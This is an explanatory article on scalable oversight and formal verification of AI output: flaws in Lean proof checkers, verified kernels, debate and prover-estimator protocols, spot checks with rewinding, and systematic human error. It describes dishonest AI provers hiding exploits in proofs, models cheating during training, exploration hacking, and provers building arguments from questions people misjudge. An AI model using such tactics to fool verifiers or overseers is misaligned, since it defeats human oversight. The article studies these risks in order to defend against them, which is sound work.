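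Similar errors also occur by accident. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI models. The checks produced 4,833 warnings on about 10,000 problems. For 398 of these warnings, a program could prove a defect, such as a counterexample to the statement or contradictory assumptions. The true error rate is unclear because many of the other warnings may be false alarms and the collections overlap. Some defects made a problem trivial and others made it impossible, so they could raise or lower a model's score.

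The danger is greater when the prover writes the statement as well as the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, warns that readers need to test AI-written code before relying on the fact that it passed the kernel. In many cases, including these papers, nobody had yet done so systematically. Even so, the papers without Lean code were probably riskier. OpenAI had withdrawn three of them because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a kernel would catch.

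A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof didn't follow the written argument. A reader therefore can't use the kernel's acceptance of the Lean proof as evidence for each step of the written version. The mismatch doesn't make the theorem false, because a valid formal proof can take a different route.

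Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so no automatic translator into Lean can be perfectly faithful. People can still check one short statement carefully. Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to check than most because its statement mentions only whole numbers and powers. The proof uses more complicated objects, but a badly chosen definition of one of them couldn't change the theorem's meaning. It could only make the proof harder or impossible to complete.

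It is safest for people to settle on the statement to be proved before the prover starts, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem. Claims about software are often harder to state, since someone has to spell out what counts as safe behaviour. In the Linux example, the proof covers only the condition that the operating system's analysis constructs, so a valid proof does not rule out dangers which that condition omits.

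### Proving the checker correct

A proof that the checker itself is sound would cover attacks nobody has tried. This idea predates current AI models. *A self-verifying theorem prover*, a 2009 thesis, starts with a checker that accepts only the most basic steps and is so simple that people can confirm its soundness by reading it. The thesis then builds a series of more capable checkers, up to Level 11, each accepting new kinds of step so that later proofs can be shorter.

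*Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an effort to write down the logic of Lean's existing design formally and prove that a kernel implements it. Before it was complete, the effort exposed one soundness bug. De Moura says that it would also have exposed the Collatz flaw, but in July the proof of consistency did not yet cover the kind of definition involved.

In October 2026, Lean gained con-leche, a kernel with a finished proof of consistency. Claude wrote the kernel and proved it consistent under close supervision by Breitner, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The proof shows that any definitions and theorems the kernel accepts all hold together in some mathematical structure. Since False holds in no structure, the kernel can't accept a proof of it. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so users don't have to give up speed.

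The guarantee still depends on several assumptions. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and some such assumption is unavoidable because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so a hidden bug there could in principle have let through a false proof of con-leche's consistency. Checking the proof with other kernels reduces that risk. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also introduce errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. A false proof would then probably need to exploit bugs in two different compilers or their supporting software.

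Cai and colleagues took a similar approach with Keel, published in November 2026 to replace the flawed Linux checker. They first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean and proved that it accepts only valid proofs. They then wrote a version in a small part of the C programming language and proved that it behaves like the function and has no memory errors. The proofs cover every possible input, including those a hostile prover might construct.

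Keel rejected the forged proofs that had fooled the old checker. In a test on 1,891 genuine proofs, it accepted every proof that the old checker had accepted and 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected. It was also 1.3 times as fast. Users still have to trust the part of Linux that specifies what must be proved, the formal description of the computer's arithmetic, and the tools that turn the verified program into machine code.

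### Why a kernel is easier to repair than a learned verifier

Developers repair a kernel after someone finds an attack, much as they retrain a learned verifier. Unlike a learned verifier, though, a kernel has an exact specification, the rules of its logic, and developers can repair it to match. In July, they found that the official kernel had failed to check part of a definition, and they added the missing check. This blocks every proof that relies on the omission, including proofs nobody has written yet.

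KataGo's developers had no such rule to restore and could only retrain the Go program on examples of known attacks. Retraining OpenAI's small verifiers required an answer key, whereas everyone knows without one that a proof of False must be wrong.

Lean's specification is not quite as complete as this suggests. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a Lean programmer named Thomas says that Lean's logic has no full mathematical description and is partly defined by whatever the kernel accepts. The complicated definitions behind the Collatz flaw are among the hardest parts to describe. Con-leche's proof narrows this gap. Developers could recognise the July flaw without a full description because it led to a contradiction.

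A dishonest prover, however, would exploit the flaw inside a long proof of a believable theorem instead of submitting a proof of False. The Collatz disproof drew attention partly because its conclusion was so surprising. Thomas has bet his co-author, Max, $256 that this won't happen within a year. Max wins if an AI-generated proof passes Comparator and experienced Lean users take at least 48 hours to find the flaw, which could be a bug or a subtly wrong statement.

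Max expects that models trained to produce Lean proofs will learn to cheat, as models have in other kinds of training, and thinks that some tricks will get past human reviewers. Thomas also expects models to cheat but thinks they will be caught sooner. He argues that Lean has a limited number of places to hide an exploit and that its users can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways. For instance, writing out the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code produces an error. His argument depends on people having a reason to look, which is less likely if an overseer receives thousands of plausible proofs a day.

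Repairs also let people correct past mistakes. Claude completed the Fermat proof in August, before the September fixes, but anyone can run the same files through a newer kernel. If an old proof relied on a flaw since repaired, the new kernel will reject it. A retrained verifier can also re-evaluate old answers, but when its verdict changes, the overseer needs other evidence to know which verdict was right.

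## Can such guarantees cover claims that rest on human judgment?

A proof checker needs a statement with an exact meaning, but overseers often want to know whether people would approve of something if they examined it carefully. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and only people can judge whether it is. Paying experts to read a whole contract every time the model needs feedback in training would be far too expensive.

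Nobody can write down the full procedure an expert uses to judge a clause, so theorists treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that gives answers without showing how it reached them. They look for protocols in which the verifier consults the oracle only a few times but still rejects nearly every false claim.

### Why one prover is not enough in general

The sum-check protocol needs the computation written as a formula, because the verifier evaluates it at random values such as 5, not only at 0 and 1. Human judgment gives no answer at those random values. For example, an expert can judge each clause of a contract, but the random values don't correspond to any clause. Mathematicians can define a polynomial that matches the expert's answers on the real clauses and also has values elsewhere. But calculating one of those other values generally requires the answers for all the clauses,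 which is the work the verifier is meant to avoid.

A proof system "relativizes" if its guarantees still hold when everyone involved can consult an oracle, whatever answers the oracle gives. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because it is false for some oracles. Chen and colleagues quote researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as saying that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

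Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no single-prover system can do this efficiently for all computations. Their theorem uses an oracle with random but fixed answers. For some computations of t steps, the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle can't grow more slowly than t. The verifier could run the whole computation itself with at most t questions, so the prover saves it very little. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages, and even if the system only has to be sound against provers with limited computing power.

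Suppose a contract has a million sentences and is acceptable only if every sentence is. One sentence, which could be anywhere, is bad. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if that sentence were fine. The verifier will notice a difference only if it asks the oracle about that sentence, and with 1,000 questions it has a 0.1% chance of doing so. Talking to the prover for longer doesn't help, because the prover's messages would be the same for a good contract.

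The theorem does not rule out every such guarantee. A second prover could point to the bad sentence, or the claim might be of a kind that never depends on just a few of the oracle's answers. A protocol could also exploit a known mathematical pattern in those answers, but human judgment has no obvious pattern of the right kind.

### Debate between two provers

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, but their theory let the honest debater use unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed "doubly-efficient" protocols, in which the honest debater and the verifier both do limited work.

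In a simple version, one model writes out its argument step by step, including the judgment it expects people to make at each step. A second model, the critic, may point to one step as wrong, and people judge only that step. A false conclusion requires at least one wrong step, which an honest critic can point to, while a dishonest critic has no wrong step to point to if every step is right. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also prove a version for people whose answers vary at random, and they checked that proof in Lean.

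Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, if both debaters are all-powerful, a judge can decide a debate about a computation made of s elementary logical operations by reading only log₂ s + 3 bits. With about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation the critic disputes, then three more for that operation's two inputs and claimed output.

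Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. The theorem for doubly-efficient debate doesn't require equal ability. The honest model wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, as long as the honest model can carry out or check the whole computation itself. For a computation of T steps, this takes work roughly proportional to T log T. But in practice, a much stronger prover may produce arguments that no available critic can follow, in which case the guarantee fails. Evenly matched models make this less likely.

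The critic also has to predict how people would judge each step, and the prover has to write its reasoning in steps that people could judge. The assumption of truthfulness is harder to meet. Developers would train the two models to win debates against each other and hope that this rewards exposing errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists "exploration hacking" among the remaining problems, meaning that a model might avoid trying some high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them.

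Brown-Cohen and his co-authors propose using no human judgments after training. Users would trust the first model's answer unless the critic pointed out a flaw. The protection would depend entirely on the critic behaving as it did in training.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires the prover to write out the full argument in a form that people could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be impossibly long, even when a version that only another AI could judge is short. In recursive debate, an alternative, the prover splits its claim into a few subclaims, the critic picks one to dispute, and the prover then splits that one. After several rounds, they reach a question simple enough for a person to judge.

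A dishonest prover can split an easy question into hard ones. Barnes and Christiano described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people. In the standard example, the prover claims that a number x is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows both models that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them is practically impossible.

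The prover claims that no number from 2 up to the square root of x divides x, then splits this range into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false. The critic knows from the start that the overall claim is false, but it doesn't know which subclaim is, so it has to guess. The prover then splits the chosen interval into ten more. After six rounds, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the critic's chosen interval still contains a factor. The critic will almost certainly end up disputing a true statement and lose the debate.

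A judge could also run the quick test, so this question doesn't need a debate. But a long argument about the safety of a piece of software, for example, could have the same structure, and the judge would have no quick test for it. An honest critic's general doubts would then not count unless the critic could find the flaw.

### Asking for probabilities instead

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second model's job from finding the flaw to estimating how likely the subclaims are to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The prover gains only if it is right about the direction of the error.

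In the prime number example, the estimator can assign equal probability to each of the ten subclaims being the only false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, while the original claim is certainly false. Suppose the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, and the correct answer is then revealed. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. On average the prover gains nothing from obfuscation, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

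The soundness proof shows that, for any prover, some estimator using comparable computing power can keep the prover's average gain from dishonesty small. The computing power is only loosely comparable if each claim has many parts, because the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. With three subclaims this factor is 512, and with ten it is about a billion. Doubly-efficient debate can withstand a dishonest prover with far more computing power than the critic, whereas this proof allows a weak human judge but requires the estimator helping the judge to have computing power comparable to the prover's.

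An honest prover also has to know the answers to its own subclaims, and its argument has to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. When ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims create only small doubts about the conclusion. The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument, which keeps it sound but makes it incomplete.

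In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version because their original definition of stability had led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected guarantee still holds only on average over a collection of questions, so a prover could get away with lying about a few of them.

### Spotting an argument that is too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed that weakness. In its protocol, the critic can either show that the prover's argument is too fragile, which wins the debate at once, or dispute a randomly chosen subclaim. The paper's example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it.

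Suppose there are 99 papers. If the prover says that 66 support the claim, it must be wrong about at least 17 of them for the majority to be overturned. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 26% chance of picking one the prover is wrong about. If the prover says that 50 support the claim, one error is enough to overturn the majority, and the critic's chance may be as low as 2%. The table also shows the chance that the critic is still on a false claim after five rounds, if every round has the same structure.

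| Papers said to support the claim | Smallest number that must be false | Chance of picking a false one | Chance after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 1 in 30 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 1 in 880 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 1 in 65,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 1 in 312 million |

With 66 supporting papers at each round, about 4,100 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would give a 99% chance of catching the lie. That is still a lot of judgments, but far fewer than the 9.5 billion questions at the bottom of the full tree of subclaims. With 50 supporting papers, random choice is hopeless, and the critic should instead object that the argument is too fragile.

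This protocol protects each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. The critic also needs much less ability than in the earlier protocols, because it only has to calculate the right probabilities and draw at random. It doesn't have to understand the prover's argument well enough to find the flaw.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box. With d rounds and a fragility of ρ at each, finding a false subclaim takes at least on the order of ρ^d queries, including the judgments that the models predict for themselves. If a claim needs all q of its parts to be true, ρ equals q, and choosing parts at random saves nothing over checking them all. Many legal contracts and mathematical proofs have this form. For them, an overseer would still need a critic that can check the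 whole argument, or some knowledge about human judgment beyond the answers it gives.

### One prover and random spot checks

Chen and colleagues wanted to do without the second model, since overseers most need a good verifier when they don't know whether they can trust any model. The impossibility result rules this out for computations that depend on every one of the oracle's answers. They therefore considered "robust" computations, whose output stays the same if a small share of those answers change.

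Some protocols start with the prover's claimed answers to all the questions that people would have had to judge. Given these answers, the rest is an ordinary computation, so an interactive proof can show that they lead to the claimed result. The verifier then checks a random sample of the answers by asking people the same questions.

If at least 1% of the human judgments in a computation must be false to change its result, each random check of a changed result has at least a 1% chance of finding a false one. The chance that 460 checks all miss is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 1%, whether the computation uses ten thousand judgments or ten billion. But if a single false judgment among a million can change the result, 460 checks will miss it 99.95% of the time. To have a 99% chance of finding it, the verifier would need to check 990,000 judgments.

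The prover must not be able to change its answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. This is hardest to prevent when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the prover could then alter the questions too. Chen and colleagues solve this by having the prover send checksums, short summaries of its answers, at the start, so that the verifier can detect later changes.

They suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. This makes each judgment more reliable, but when every part of a claim matters, the result still depends on a tiny share of the judgments. Suppose a contract has 1,000 sentences and five people judge each one. Changing three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%, is enough to get one bad sentence judged acceptable. With more people per sentence, the share falls towards 0.05%.

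### Rewinding the prover

An AI model differs from the provers in classical theory because its operators can save and restore its state. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reduce the work that spot checks require. Before each check, the verifier returns the prover to its state when it settled on its answers. That state contains no record of the other checks, so the prover can't adapt its answers to them.

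For robust computations, even a prover with unlimited computing power provably has at most a one-in-three chance of getting a false result accepted. Repeating the protocol lowers this chance as far as the verifier likes. If changing a share ε of the answers can't alter the result, the verifier needs a number of human judgments roughly proportional to 1/ε, whatever the size of the computation. The honest prover's work and the verifier's one-time preparation are both roughly proportional to the size of the computation. The protocol uses no cryptography, so it doesn't rely on hardness assumptions that a new algorithm could break.

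The guarantee holds only if the verifier can rewind every place where the prover can store information. A model answering questions in a sealed environment might meet this condition. An agent that can write files, send messages or leave notes for other copies of itself would not, unless its operators could rewind all of those too.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. They replaced the human judge with a small image classifier that sees only six pixels at a time and names the right digit for 59.4% of such views. The computation determined whether the classifier would name a particular digit for most of a large set of views. As the number of views rose from 256 to 67 million, the verifier typically queried the classifier between 74 and 80 times. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

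At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as the direct calculation, while the prover took about 60 times as long. In a separate test on an ordinary computation with no judge, the rewinding prover was about twice as fast as the prover in a leading cryptographic system.

The digit experiment measured how much work the protocol takes. It did not test resistance to attack, since all the provers were honest, and the low error rate comes from the proof. The researchers chose images on which the classifier's majority was right and fairly clear. They point out that a verifier could have estimated such a majority without a prover, from about as many random views. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers than take a majority, and they have not yet tested such a case.

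### What happened when researchers trained such protocols

These theorems guarantee that a good strategy exists, but not that a neural network will learn it. Hammond and Adam-Day compared several protocols, including debate, by training GPT-4o-mini to check short programs with GPT-4o as the prover. The incorrect programs contained subtle bugs, typically a change of about seven characters.

Every protocol made the verifier somewhat more accurate than one trained alone. The gain was largest when the verifier could question one prover repeatedly or two provers separately. Debate was among the protocols that helped less.

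Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols reduced this number, and questioning two provers separately reduced it most. The verifiers trained alone or with debate had learned to reject too many programs. When the researchers replaced some of the verifiers' guesses with the correct answers during training, persistent failures fell under every protocol, and debate did particularly well. The ranking of protocols therefore depends partly on how researchers train the models.

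On Hammond and Adam-Day's simpler task of comparing two graphs, repeated questioning of one prover worked well, while debate brought no improvement. Questioning suits this task because the verifier has an easy strategy, which is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the strong guarantees from complexity theory don't carry over to trained networks, and that nobody should treat these methods in their current form as ensuring safety. They also note that such training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

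### When people are wrong in the same direction

Even a perfect protocol of this kind proves only what follows from the oracle's answers. In the experiment with handwritten digits, if a badly written 4 looked like a 9 in most views, the protocol would correctly prove that the majority vote is for 9. Similarly, a sound protocol for human judgment can prove that people would approve of a plan, but not that they would be right to approve it.

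Taking a majority vote can reduce random mistakes in human judgment. If each person has an independent 20% chance of misjudging a question, a majority of five will be wrong about 6% of the time, and a larger group will do better. But if everyone shares the same misconception, asking more people only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause such systematic errors when people check the work of more capable models.

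A strong prover can make the problem worse by looking for these errors. Even if people are wrong about only one question in a thousand, a prover that can build its argument entirely from those questions will pass all 460 spot checks. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, points out that the questions people normally face differ from those that trained debaters would choose for them. A low error rate on the first set is little evidence of a low rate on the second. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues similarly that in AI-written safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

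The prover has less freedom to do this if people decide in advance which questions to ask. The protocols of Chen and Guan and their colleagues work this way, since the computation is fixed before the prover starts. In recursive debate, the prover chooses how to divide up its claim. Some risk remains even with fixed questions, because the prover may still write the document that people are judging. It could draft a contract with clauses that lawyers reliably misread.

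AISI's post proposes a partial remedy. The critic may overrule the human answers to some questions, as long as its rule for choosing them covers at most a small share ε of a reference set of questions. The prover then wins only if its argument holds without those answers. If the reference set consists of questions people normally face, the critic can defeat an argument that rests entirely on rare human mistakes.

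The remedy can also defeat true claims. A reader replying to the post pointed out that the questions on one specialised topic may be a tiny share of the reference set, so a dishonest critic could overrule all of them. Using the questions that trained debaters actually ask would avoid this, but people would then have to be right about nearly all of those questions, and a strong prover may have undermined that accuracy.

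The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε when there is often no independent source of correct answers. One reply was that larger teams of experts, with more time, could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Another was to raise ε until the protocol starts rejecting too much useful work, then lower it slightly. That setting would depend on how much useful work developers can accept losing, so it may give less protection than the actual rate of human error requires.
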